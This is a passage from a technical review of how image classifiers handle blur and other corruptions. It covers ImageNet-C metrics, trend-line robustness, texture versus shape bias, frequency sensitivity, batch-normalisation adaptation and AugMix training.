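A network that makes many mistakes on clear photographs will make many on degraded ones too, and the corruption error counts them all. A second measure counts only the mistakes that the corruption adds. With E₀ and A₀ for the error rates on clear photographs,

relative corruption error = (E₁ + … + E₅ − 5E₀) / (A₁ + … + A₅ − 5A₀).

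In an invented example, a network gets 24% of clear photographs wrong, and 40, 50, 65, 75 and 85% wrong at the five severities of fog. AlexNet gets 43.5% of clear photographs wrong, and 70, 75, 82, 88 and 92% of the foggy ones. The network's errors under fog add up to 315 and AlexNet's to 407, so the network's corruption error, the ratio of the two, is 77%. Subtracting five times the clean error from each sum leaves 195 for the network and 189.5 for AlexNet, so the relative corruption error is 103%. The network makes fewer errors than AlexNet at every severity, but on average fog raises its error rate slightly more than it raises AlexNet's.

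### Better classifiers, about the same losses

The real results from 2019 were much like the invented example. The table gives the error on clear photographs and both measures averaged over the 15 corruptions. All values are percentages, and lower is better.

| Network | Error on clear photographs | Mean corruption error | Mean relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
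| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, error on clear photographs nearly halved and mean corruption error fell by about a quarter, but the relative measure got slightly worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed and that the gains on degraded photographs came mostly from higher overall accuracy. They called the classifiers of the time "decidedly subhuman", but they based this on earlier comparisons such as Dodge and Karam's and did not test people on ImageNet-C.

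That conclusion depends partly on Hendrycks and Dietterich's choice to subtract accuracy on corrupted photographs from accuracy on clear ones. AlexNet gets only 56.5% of clear photographs right, so it has less accuracy to lose than ResNet-50, which gets 76.1% right. Working back from the published figures, AlexNet averages about 21% correct on the corrupted photographs and ResNet-50 about 39%. ResNet-50 therefore loses 37 percentage points and AlexNet 35, which puts ResNet-50 slightly behind on the relative measure. But ResNet-50 keeps about half of its correct answers and AlexNet only 37%, so dividing the two accuracies instead of subtracting them would show an improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

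The relative measure is also sensitive to small differences where AlexNet loses little accuracy. AlexNet loses only 17 points under JPEG compression, so each extra point that another network loses adds about six percentage points to its score. SqueezeNet, a small network with about AlexNet's accuracy on clear photographs, has a relative corruption error of 229% for JPEG.

Even among networks trained only on clear photographs, the one that is more accurate on clear photographs is not always more accurate on corrupted ones. DenseNet-121, one of the newer designs in the lower rows, makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clear photographs but fewer on corrupted ones. ResNeXt-50, another newer design, is only one point more accurate than ResNet-50 on clear photographs, but its mean corruption error is 68.2%, compared with 76.7% for ResNet-50.

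Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a noise-removal program on the photographs before ResNet-50 classified them, and the mean corruption error rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. The program helped with noisy pictures but did more harm under the other corruptions, probably because it removed fine detail from pictures that had little noise. A test with noise alone would have made the program look like an improvement.

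### Measuring robustness from a trend line

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) estimated how much accuracy a network should be expected to lose given its clean accuracy, which neither subtracting nor dividing can show. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. For each distribution shift, they plotted every model's accuracy on the shifted test against its accuracy on the standard one, and fitted a line through the 78 models that had ordinary ImageNet training with no special attempt at robustness. Because accuracy can't go above 100% but a straight line can, they stretched both axes near the ends, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%.

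A model's effective robustness is its accuracy after the shift minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its clean accuracy. In an invented example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. If ordinary models with those clean accuracies usually score 70% and 82% after the shift, the first model has an effective robustness of +5 percentage points and the second has −6, even though the second is still more accurate after the shift.

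A model can have high effective robustness and still not be worth using, because a training method can lower accuracy on both clear and degraded images and still leave the model above the line. Taori and colleagues found this with adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images altered to fool it. They used a test of how steady a model's answers are across neighbouring video frames, which scores the model on the frame it handles worst in each set. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but the ResNet-50 versions scored 8.5 points lower on average than the same network without adversarial training.

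Among ordinary models, accuracy on ImageNet's clean images accounts for nearly all of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs that other researchers gathered by repeating ImageNet's procedure. All of the models do worse on the new photographs, although people do about equally well on both sets. ImageNetV2's photographs aren't degraded, so this result alone doesn't show whether clean accuracy predicts accuracy on blurred images.

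Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the method to corruptions one at a time. They trained more than 3,000 models, including neural networks and older methods such as random forests, most of them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Clean accuracy accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy between models under fog, and for over 94% under seven other corruptions, including defocus blur, snow and frost. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of CIFAR-10 data moved it along the line relating clean to corrupted accuracy, and rarely off it. Under Gaussian noise, however, clean accuracy accounted for only 44% of the variation.

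For classifiers with ordinary training, clean accuracy predicts ranking well under defocus blur or fog but poorly under noise. Even when the trend is very regular, accuracy can be far lower on degraded images than on clean ones. ResNet-50, for example, scores 76% on clean images and 39% on degraded ones. Miller's models also range from very weak to very strong, which makes a close fit easier to get. A buyer usually has to choose between models with nearly the same clean accuracy, and for that choice the scatter around the trend line matters more than the overall trend.

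### Why noise is an exception

Miller and colleagues explain both the line and the exception with a highly simplified model. Each image is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two categories. Images in one category scatter around a point μ and images in the other around −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. A classifier takes a weighted sum of the numbers and picks a category by whether the sum is positive. If w is its list of weights, scaled to length one, its accuracy on clean images is Φ(w·μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations.

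Now let a shift multiply the distance between the categories by α, multiply the spread by γ, and push their centres apart or together by an amount β along some random direction Δ. The accuracy becomes

Φ( (α/γ)·(w·μ/σ) + (β/γσ)·(w·Δ) ).

The first term is the old quantity times α/γ, a ratio that is the same for every classifier. The second term is close to zero when d is large, because two unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, for example, so w·Δ is typically about 1/55 in size. When accuracies are converted back into standard deviations, all the classifiers therefore lie close to one line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 90% clean accuracy falls to about 82%, and one with 99% falls to about 95%.

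The prediction depends on the shift multiplying every classifier's spread by the same factor. Photographs vary much more in their coarse patterns than in their fine ones, while Gaussian noise adds the same amount of variation to both. The spread will therefore grow many times over for a classifier that relies on fine patterns, but hardly change for one that relies on coarse patterns. Two classifiers with equal accuracy on clean images can then differ widely in accuracy on noisy ones.

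To test the idea, Miller and colleagues made noise with the same mix of coarse and fine variation as CIFAR-10's images. With this noise, clean accuracy accounted for 93% of the variation between models, up from 44%. This is good evidence that the mismatch is a large part of the reason, but the explanation is incomplete. Defocus blur also treats coarse and fine patterns very differently, and the simple model does not obviously explain why accuracy under blur stays so close to the line. Many corruptions also follow a line more closely on ImageNet-C than on the CIFAR-10 version of the test, and Miller and colleagues do not know why.

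The relationship can fail more badly outside these benchmarks. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumour tissue on microscope slides, then tested them on slides from a hospital not used in training. Models that scored 95% on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with features irrelevant to the task can reverse the relationship, so that models that are more accurate on familiar data are less accurate on new data.

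Deliberate training is the other thing that can move a model off the line. Taori and colleagues found that several specially trained models scored well above it on corrupted photographs, and the Tübingen network trained on blur is an extreme case. Clean accuracy predicts little about how such a model will handle degraded images unless we also know what it was trained on.

### Blur from a program and blur from a camera

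ImageNet-C's usefulness depends on how closely its programmed blur resembles the blur in real photographs, and there are reasons to doubt that the two are similar enough. In a real photograph, the amount of defocus depends on distance, so a dog may be blurred while the fence behind it is sharp, but a program usually blurs the whole picture equally. A camera's lens also blurs the light before the sensor adds noise, whereas a program blurs the noise along with the rest of the finished photograph, which makes the result unnaturally smooth.

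Taori and colleagues tested whether models with high effective robustness on artificial corruptions also had it on unmodified photographs from new sources. The correlation was 0.24 for ImageNetV2 and about zero for ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual poses and settings. They concluded that average performance on artificial corruptions does not predict robustness to the changes that occur naturally between collections of photographs.

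In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) tested models on 1,000 real blurred photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, which they collected by searching Flickr for the category names together with the word "blurry". They report that performance on ImageNet-C's artificial blur tracks performance on the real blurred photographs, and that altering training photographs by program also raised accuracy on the real blurred ones. They present these findings as evidence against Taori's position.

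The two findings conflict less than that suggests. The photographs in ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet are mostly not blurred, and there's no strong reason why skill with blur should help a network recognise a chair lying on its side. Taori and colleagues found considerably higher correlations, 0.61 and 0.52, for two sets of single video frames, which are more likely to contain motion blur and compression. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG compression raised its accuracy by 6.3 points on one of those sets, which consists of YouTube frames. Taori and colleagues leave the reason open, but a plausible one is that the frames really are degraded in roughly the ways that the programs imitate. By contrast, when Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on North American shop fronts and tested them on French ones, error rates roughly doubled, and no method of altering the training photographs helped much.

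So programmed blur seems to be a fair substitute for real blur but a poor one for unfamiliar places, objects or viewpoints. The evidence on blur is limited, though. With a thousand photographs, about ten per category, a measured overall accuracy of 50% is uncertain by about three points either way. The photographs also have no sharp counterparts, so one can't tell how much of a network's error comes from blur and how much from the subjects people happen to photograph badly. The worst cases are probably missing too, since people who label a picture "blurry" and upload it anyway presumably think others can still see what it shows.

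### Gains from resembling the test

Since 2019 researchers have published many methods that lower the mean corruption error. Most use data augmentation, which means altering the training photographs by program to make them more varied. Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule allows training on distortions that look much like those in the test. Uniform noise is allowed, for example, and it differs from the benchmark's Gaussian noise only in how the random amounts are distributed. A lower error could therefore mean that a network copes better with degradations in general, or only that its training images resembled the test images.

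The four extra corruptions don't settle the question. Mintun and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that these corruptions look much like the ones in the main test. Speckle noise is close to the other noises, and Gaussian blur is close to defocus blur. Mintun's group therefore assembled ten new corruptions, called ImageNet-C̄ (read "C-bar"), so that researchers could test models on more than the original 15.

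The same point weakens some later work, such as *BIRD* (2025), which transfers robustness from "teacher" networks to "student" networks. The teachers are trained on the 15 main corruptions, a practice Hendrycks and Dietterich had discouraged, and the students are then tested on the four extra ones, one from each of the benchmark's groups. A student that handles Gaussian blur after its teacher was trained on defocus blur has generalised a little, but not to anything very unfamiliar.

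Other evidence suggests that resemblance between training and test degradations matters a great deal. When Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on some of ImageNet-C's corruptions, the networks mostly became robust only to those, much as the Tübingen networks had with their two kinds of noise. But resemblance probably isn't the whole explanation. DeepAugment, one of the methods that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, passes each training photograph through another network with randomly damaged weights, which produces distortions not designed to resemble fog or blur. It still beat other methods on ImageNet-C. It also lowered the error rate on paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet's objects from 63.9% to 57.8%, though these differ considerably from the images used in training. It is safest to treat a low corruption error as a real gain on degradations like those in the test,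 and to check its value elsewhere with degradations of a different kind.

### ImageNet-C in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still routinely use ImageNet-C, but increasingly alongside other tests. For example, *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports results on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C̄ and a set of 12 corruptions that account for the scene's three-dimensional layout.

ImageNet-C no longer separates the largest models well. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 models, many of them trained on web-scale collections, on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad categories. The stronger models' scores levelled off close together. Li and colleagues describe average accuracy as staying near or above 60%, and some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable if the strongest corruptions hide the object. They also found that the web collections contain photographs much like ImageNet-C's, with real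 blur, noise and compression. A web-scale model's high score may therefore come partly from training on similar images, which the 2019 rule was meant to exclude, so they built a replacement with stranger distortions.

Researchers also disagree about which parts of the test to run. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses only the highest severity, following earlier work on test-time adaptation, while *SwordBench* (2026) leaves it out because the corruption often obscures the object. Their results can't sensibly go in one table, even though both are labelled ImageNet-C.

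*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compared the Gaussian blur in ImageNet-C's software with the "Gaussian blur" in a program for judging picture quality. Both number severity from 1 to 5, but the numbers do not correspond, because one program's steps are meant as a stress test and the other's are meant to look even to a viewer. Within ImageNet-C's own software, the severity steps are uneven, and for some corruptions the measured damage does not even rise steadily.

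Becker and colleagues keep the severity levels as they are and measure how far the degraded pictures at each level differ from the originals. They use the difference between pixel values, changes in local structure, and a learned measure in which a neural network estimates how different two pictures look. They also sort degradations by where the damage arose (the scene, the lens or sensor, the camera's processing and compression, or transmission) and by what it looks like, using 11 categories such as noise, blur or occlusion. The combinations reduce to 12 groups. Defocus, motion blur and over-smoothing by a phone's software all look like blur but have different causes, and a system that handles one may fail on another. In 2016, for example, Vasiljevic's group found that training on defocus slightly lowered accuracy on blur from sideways motion.

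Becker and colleagues applied the scheme to 59 degradations and to programs that locate objects in street scenes, kitchens and other everyday photographs, so it is not yet clear how useful it is for classifiers. The measurements describe how much a picture has changed, and they warn against treating this as a measure of how much harder the picture has become to recognise. The amount of change and the difficulty of recognition can differ widely, as they did for Harmon's block portraits.

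## Why networks trained on clear images fail on blurred ones

A network that trains on blurred photographs can recognise them very well, so blur must leave enough information for recognition. Since late 2018, researchers have proposed three overlapping explanations for why networks trained only on clear photographs can't use that information. The networks may rely on an object's texture rather than its shape, they may depend on fine detail, and degraded pictures may push their internal signals outside the range their later layers were trained on. Most of the experiments behind these explanations used many kinds of degradation, or none, so they provide less evidence about blur than about how networks recognise images in general.

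### Texture and shape

An elephant's skin is grey and wrinkled from almost any angle. A network could learn to answer "elephant" whenever it detects that skin, without learning what shape an elephant is. Blur would badly affect such a network, because it removes the texture of skin and fur long before it removes the animal's outline.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The researchers began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as an animal's coat or a mass of bottles, and kept only those that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then used a style-transfer program to make the local patterns in each object photograph match one of the textures while preserving the layout.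 This produced 1,280 pictures, including a cat with the skin of an elephant. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

An observer's shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. People in another group still often picked the shape when the researchers told them to ignore it and pick the texture. The measure leaves out answers that match neither. Both people and networks gave many of these, because the program made some objects hard to recognise.

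Networks may rely on texture because their training rarely requires anything else. Geirhos and colleagues tested a BagNet that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show the shape of most objects. The correct label was still among its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet's test photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. The same kind of BagNet reached only 10.0% when trained and tested on these pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81% and coped better than an ordinary ResNet-50 with most distortions, including noise. The researchers concluded that relying on shape could explain why people are so robust.

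Blur was the exception. On ImageNet-C, the stylised training lowered the corruption error for Gaussian noise from 79.8% to 71.2%, but raised it for defocus blur from 74.7% to 88.8%. Some of that rise is due to the network's lower accuracy on clear photographs, which fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but the same network still improved on noise. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings contain a lot of high-frequency detail and that the network came to rely on sharp edges. Training on both repainted and ordinary photographs lowered the error for defocus blur to 69.6%.

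A network with a strong shape bias can still do badly under blur, because recognising shape can depend on fine detail. A crisp outline needs high spatial frequencies and softens as soon as blur removes them. Some textures are coarser, such as a zebra's stripes, which can be broad enough to survive a good deal of blur.

### Dependence on fine detail

Fourier analysis describes a picture as a sum of striped patterns, from broad stripes (low spatial frequencies) to fine ones (high spatial frequencies). This allows a more direct test of whether networks depend on fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs from which they had removed most spatial frequencies. With only the lowest frequencies left, the photographs looked like blobs of colour, but a network still classified over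 30% of them correctly. With only the highest left, people could hardly see anything in the photographs, but a network classified about 50% correctly.

A network trained on complete photographs can therefore use fine patterns that people barely notice, and nothing in ordinary training discourages this. To test which frequencies affect a trained network, Yin and colleagues added a single striped pattern of fixed strength to every test photograph, recorded the error rate, and repeated this for each spacing and direction of the stripes. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. For some patterns, its accuracy on ImageNet fell below 30%, though people could still easily see what was in the photographs.

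Yin and colleagues then trained networks in ways that discourage the use of particular frequencies. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four versions of ResNet-50, averaged over the five severities of each corruption. One version was trained on photographs with random Gaussian noise added. Another had a low-pass filter in front of it, in both training and testing, that removed frequencies above about 22 cycles per image. The last had a very mild high-pass filter instead.

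| Test photographs | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 |
| Defocus blur | 50.2 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 44.1 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Low contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 |

Training with noise greatly improved accuracy on noisy images but lowered it by about nine points under fog and low contrast. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the patterns each corruption changes. Noise hides fine patterns first, so a network trained with it learns to rely on coarse ones instead. Fog and low contrast mainly change the coarse patterns, so they now do more damage. The drop under low contrast may also have a simpler cause, since a network trained to ignore faint variation will miss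 much of a picture in which everything is faint.

The low-pass filter had a similar effect, and it helped more with blur. Accuracy rose by 8 points under defocus blur and by 18 under frosted-glass blur, but fell by about 5 points on clear photographs. This is fairly direct evidence that an ordinary network loses accuracy under blur partly because it depends on fine detail. It isn't conclusive, because the network with the filter trained only on photographs without fine detail, and it may have done better because blurred photographs were more like the ones it trained on.

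Training with noise raised accuracy under defocus blur by less than 3 points, and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 it slightly lowered accuracy under defocus and motion blur. It should have helped more if dependence on fine detail were the whole explanation. One possible reason it didn't is that the noise varied in strength from picture to picture. The weakly affected pictures still had usable fine detail, so the network could have continued to rely on it when it was visible.

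Yin and colleagues also report a result that counts against their account. They made random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog and trained a network on it, expecting the network to recognise foggy images better. On CIFAR-10, this training reduced accuracy at every severity of fog, from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because it needs the low ones to recognise anything. So the frequencies that a corruption changes roughly predict which training will help, and they do so better for corruptions of fine detail than for fog.

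### The frequencies at which noise does harm

In the masking experiment by Subramanian and colleagues, noise harmed people's recognition most in a band about one octave wide. The experiment also tested 76 networks, and the researchers fitted a bell-shaped curve to each network's sensitivity across seven octaves. The curve's width at half its height ranged from 2.3 octaves, for a vision transformer (a network that cuts a picture into patches and compares them), to almost 6 octaves, for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. Noise at many low and high frequencies therefore disrupts networks but has little effect on people.

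A wide band is a plausible reason for networks to fail under noise, since noise at almost any frequency falls inside it. It is harder to link to their failure under blur. The networks' curves were centred on low frequencies, which blur mostly leaves intact, so if the curve showed which frequencies a network needs for recognition, networks should recognise blurred images better than people do. They do much worse, so the curve probably doesn't show what they need, just as it doesn't for people.

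The test conditions may also have widened the networks' curves. The grey, low-contrast photographs already differed from the ordinary colour pictures the networks were trained on. A network that barely exceeds 50% on these photographs without noise will drop below 50% when a little noise is added in almost any band, so its curve will look wide.

Networks with narrower bands tended to have a higher shape bias. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias between networks, and bandwidth, centre and height of the curve together accounted for 51%. But the networks also differed in design and training data, so this is only a correlation. The effect of adversarial training is clearer because those networks shared one design. The more adversarial training a network had, the wider its band became, even though it also got better at resisting images altered to fool it.

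### Signals outside the expected range

Another explanation is that a network still detects useful things in a degraded photograph, but that its later layers misread the signals. This explanation relies on batch normalisation, a step that many convolutional networks apply to the output of their filters. For each filter, the network subtracts the filter's average output, μ, and divides by the typical spread around that average, σ:

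normalised output = (output − μ) / σ.

During training, the network calculates μ and σ from each batch of photographs. For testing, it uses fixed values that summarise the whole training set, which here contains only clear photographs.

Suppose a filter responds to sharp edges, and its output on clear photographs averages 0 with a spread of 10. Blur softens the edges and reduces the spread to 2. An output of 4 is a strong response for a blurred photograph, but the network still divides it by 10 and passes on 0.4, which the next layer treats as a very faint edge. If the network divided by the spread for blurred photographs instead, it would pass on 2.

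In 2020, two groups tested how much accuracy a network would regain if they corrected only these averages and spreads. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues ran ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and recalculated both values from the corrupted photographs, one corruption and severity at a time, without changing any weights or using labels. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%, and the mean corruption error fell from 76.7% to 62.2%. The correction also lowered the mean corruption error of all 25 ImageNet networks they tried, often by about ten points.

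The method doesn't need many photographs. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, got ResNet-50 to 48.7% and report that about 32 photographs are enough. For smaller numbers, Schneider and colleagues combined the old values with the new ones. With n new photographs, they used

μ = (N × μ from clear photographs + n × μ from new photographs) / (N + n),

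and the same formula for σ². N sets how much weight the old values keep. If N is 16, a single new photograph counts for one part in 17. With this kind of mixing, eight photographs raised accuracy to 48.6%, and even one lowered the mean corruption error to 71.4%.

These results suggest that many of the features a network relies on are still detectable in corrupted photographs, since rescaling the signals could not restore any accuracy if those features had disappeared. But rescaling recovers only 11.5 of the 37 points of accuracy that ResNet-50 loses to corruption. Both figures are averages over 15 types of corruption, only four of which are blur.

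The correction also requires a run of photographs with the same problem, such as those from a camera in a foggy harbour. When Schneider and colleagues mixed all the corruptions and severities together, the correction reduced the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. This slightly complicates the comparison with people, because the students in the Tübingen blur experiment saw well over a thousand pictures with no degradation other than blur, which gave them an opportunity to adapt that the networks did not have.

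Batch normalisation isn't the underlying cause, however, because networks without it also do badly. Schneider and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 without it, and their mean corruption errors were about 72%, slightly better than the uncorrected network and much worse than the corrected one. They think the signals shift in these networks too, but in a way that is harder to repair. The correction also didn't help networks that had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. It barely changed the mean corruption error of one such network, from 51.7% to 51.6%, and raised that of a larger one from 45.7% to 47.3%. Perhaps the Instagram pictures already included enough poor photographs.

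### More shape bias without more robustness

Stylised training had increased both shape bias and robustness to most corruptions, but that doesn't show that the shape bias caused the robustness, because repainting photographs removes their texture and also makes the training pictures far more varied. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* with a program that traces the outlines in a photograph and discards everything else. This keeps the shapes and removes the texture without adding variety of style.

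They trained small ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet categories. One network in the table below trained only on photographs. Each of the others trained first on the pictures listed, then on a mixture of those and ordinary photographs. All of them got about 87% of clear photographs right. The middle columns count answers to 100 pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and the last column gives average percentage accuracy on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions.

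| Training pictures | Answers by shape | Answers by texture | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Outlines | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Repainted outlines | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Outlines, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Repainted outlines blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

The network trained on outlines relied on shape four times as often as the ordinary one, but was slightly less accurate on corrupted photographs. The most robust network had one of the lowest shape biases. Every network trained on repainted pictures was more robust than the two that weren't, regardless of shape bias, so Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety improves robustness and that a higher shape bias is mostly a by-product. Repainting photographs in the style of other photographs worked nearly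 as well as using paintings.

On a larger set of 400 conflicting pictures, the network trained on outlines answered by shape 193 times, compared with 63 for the ordinary network. Under Gaussian blur alone, however, their accuracy was nearly the same, at 44.5% and 43.0% respectively. The small difference is less surprising given that a traced outline is itself fine detail.

Mummadi and colleagues then retrained a very small part of the ordinary network. After normalising a signal, a network multiplies it by one learned number and adds another, which together determine how strongly each feature counts. The researchers adjusted only these numbers, using blurred photographs with the correct labels, and left the filters unchanged. Accuracy under Gaussian blur rose from 43.0% to 77.3%, recovering more than three quarters of the accuracy lost to blur. This shows that the filters were already extracting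 most of what the network needed, although it isn't a fair score on ImageNet-C.

This network probably failed under blur because it gave too much weight to features that blur destroys and too little to those that survive. Out-of-date averages can't be the main reason, because its normalisation calculates averages afresh from each picture. The same adjustment with repainted photographs raised the number of answers based on shape from 63 to 130 out of 400, so the ordinary network had also been detecting shape without making much use of it.

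Mummadi and colleagues' results are consistent with the original finding that ImageNet networks classify by texture when it conflicts with shape, but they undermine the idea that removing this preference will make a network robust. For blur, the best-supported explanation is that the network detects enough coarse information, but training on clear photographs has set the weights and scales of its signals for images with fine detail. The preference for texture is probably another result of the same training.

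### Silhouettes and newer models

Researchers still disagree about whether networks prefer texture to shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) measures how much a network depends on each feature by suppressing it in the test pictures, rather than by making the network choose between conflicting features. By this measure, models for everyday photographs depend most on shape, models for medical images on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images on texture. But *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) still treats networks as more biased towards texture than people are. It describes a set of 120,000 images that show objects with substituted textures from many viewpoints.

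The two positions may be compatible, because a network could rely more on texture when both cues are strong and still lose more accuracy when shape is missing than when texture is. The suppression test is more relevant to predicting the effects of blur, because blur removes information rather than presenting two competing cues.

Networks may also fail on blurred images because they rely on local details of shape. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, compared animal silhouettes with versions that kept the local features of the outline but disrupted their overall arrangement. They concluded that networks lack people's sensitivity to this arrangement. If a network recognises a silhouette mainly from small stretches of its outline, such as an ear or a paw, blur will remove much of what it uses, while people can still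 use the overall arrangement. This inference is drawn from sharp silhouettes and needs to be tested with blurred ones.

Much larger models now recognise silhouettes better than people do. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on tasks based on Gestalt grouping, the tendency to see separate marks or parts as wholes. Thirty were chat models that answer questions about pictures, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The other 15 turn a picture into a list of numbers that a simple program can classify. One task used 80 silhouettes from the 2018 texture study by Geirhos and colleagues, along with the answers of the ten people who saw them in that study.

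The people got about 72% of the silhouettes right, and 34 of the 45 models did better. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the people saw each silhouette for only a fifth of a second, and the 15 models that don't chat had a classifier fitted to other silhouettes from the same set. The chat models had no such classifier, but the silhouettes have been public for years and could have been in their training data.

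Higher accuracy did not make the models' mistakes more like people's. Athreya and Malladi measured error consistency, which is how much more two observers fail on the same pictures than their accuracies alone would produce. Pairs of people averaged 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, only four reached that level. The other tasks involved picking the odd colour or object out of three, and counting the colours in a scatterplot. A model's rank on one task did not reliably predict its rank on another, so there is little reason to expect a model that does well on a grouping test to do well on a quite different one, such as recognising blurred photographs.

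Athreya and Malladi tested silhouettes, not blurred pictures. A silhouette has no texture inside it, so a model that names silhouettes correctly can recognise objects without texture. If that model has trouble with blur, dependence on texture is a poor explanation. But silhouettes have sharp edges, and a model could recognise them from the fine detail of those edges and still fail once blur softens it.

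## Training on degraded images, and whether it produces human-like sight

A network trained only on clear photographs relies too heavily on fine detail, so the obvious remedy is to add degraded photographs to its training. But nobody can list every way an image might be degraded, and the Tübingen networks trained on one kind of noise failed on another. Engineers have therefore looked for training images that prepare a network for kinds of degradation not included in its training. People see many poor images, especially as babies, and vision scientists can also use these experiments to help test whether that experience is enough to make human sight as robust as it is.

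### Blending altered copies of each photograph

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, describe a method that alters every training photograph differently each time the network sees it. The program picks three chains of one to three simple operations, such as rotating the picture, sliding it sideways or reducing its number of colour levels. It applies each chain to the original, adds the three results together with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that sum to one, and blends the sum with the original using another random number m between 0 and 1:

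new picture = m × original + (1 − m) × (w₁ × chain 1 + w₂ × chain 2 + w₃ × chain 3).

The blending keeps the object recognisable, which a long chain of operations often would not. The program makes two such copies of each photograph, and training penalises the network for answering differently on the copies and the original. If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the network gives for the three versions, and M is their average, the penalty is

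[KL(p₀, M) + KL(p₁, M) + KL(p₂, M)] / 3,

where KL(p, M) is the sum of p × ln(p/M) over all the categories, and is zero when p equals M. In an invented example with two categories, a network gives "dog" a probability of 90% on the original but 50% and 40% on the copies, so the penalty is 0.11. With 90%, 85% and 80% it would be below 0.01. Training adds this penalty, times a constant, to the usual penalty for wrong labels, which pushes the network towards features that survive the alterations.

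AugMix follows ImageNet-C's rule on training by leaving out noise, blur, and changes to contrast, brightness, colour and sharpness. The table shows ResNet-50's results with AugMix alone and with AugMix plus the repainted photographs from the 2018 texture study. The top row is the error rate on clear photographs, and the others are corruption errors, which compare a network's errors with AlexNet's. All values are percentages, and lower is better.

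| Test photographs | Ordinary training | Repainted photographs added | AugMix | AugMix and repainted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 23.9 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 25.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 79 | 69 | 65 | 61 |
| Defocus blur | 82 | 77 | 70 | 69 |
| Motion blur | 84 | 76 | 66 | 63 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 82 | 66 | 72 |
| Fog | 75 | 69 | 67 | 63 |
| Low contrast | 79 | 69 | 58 | 52 |
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | 80.6 | 73.3 | 68.4 | 64.9 |

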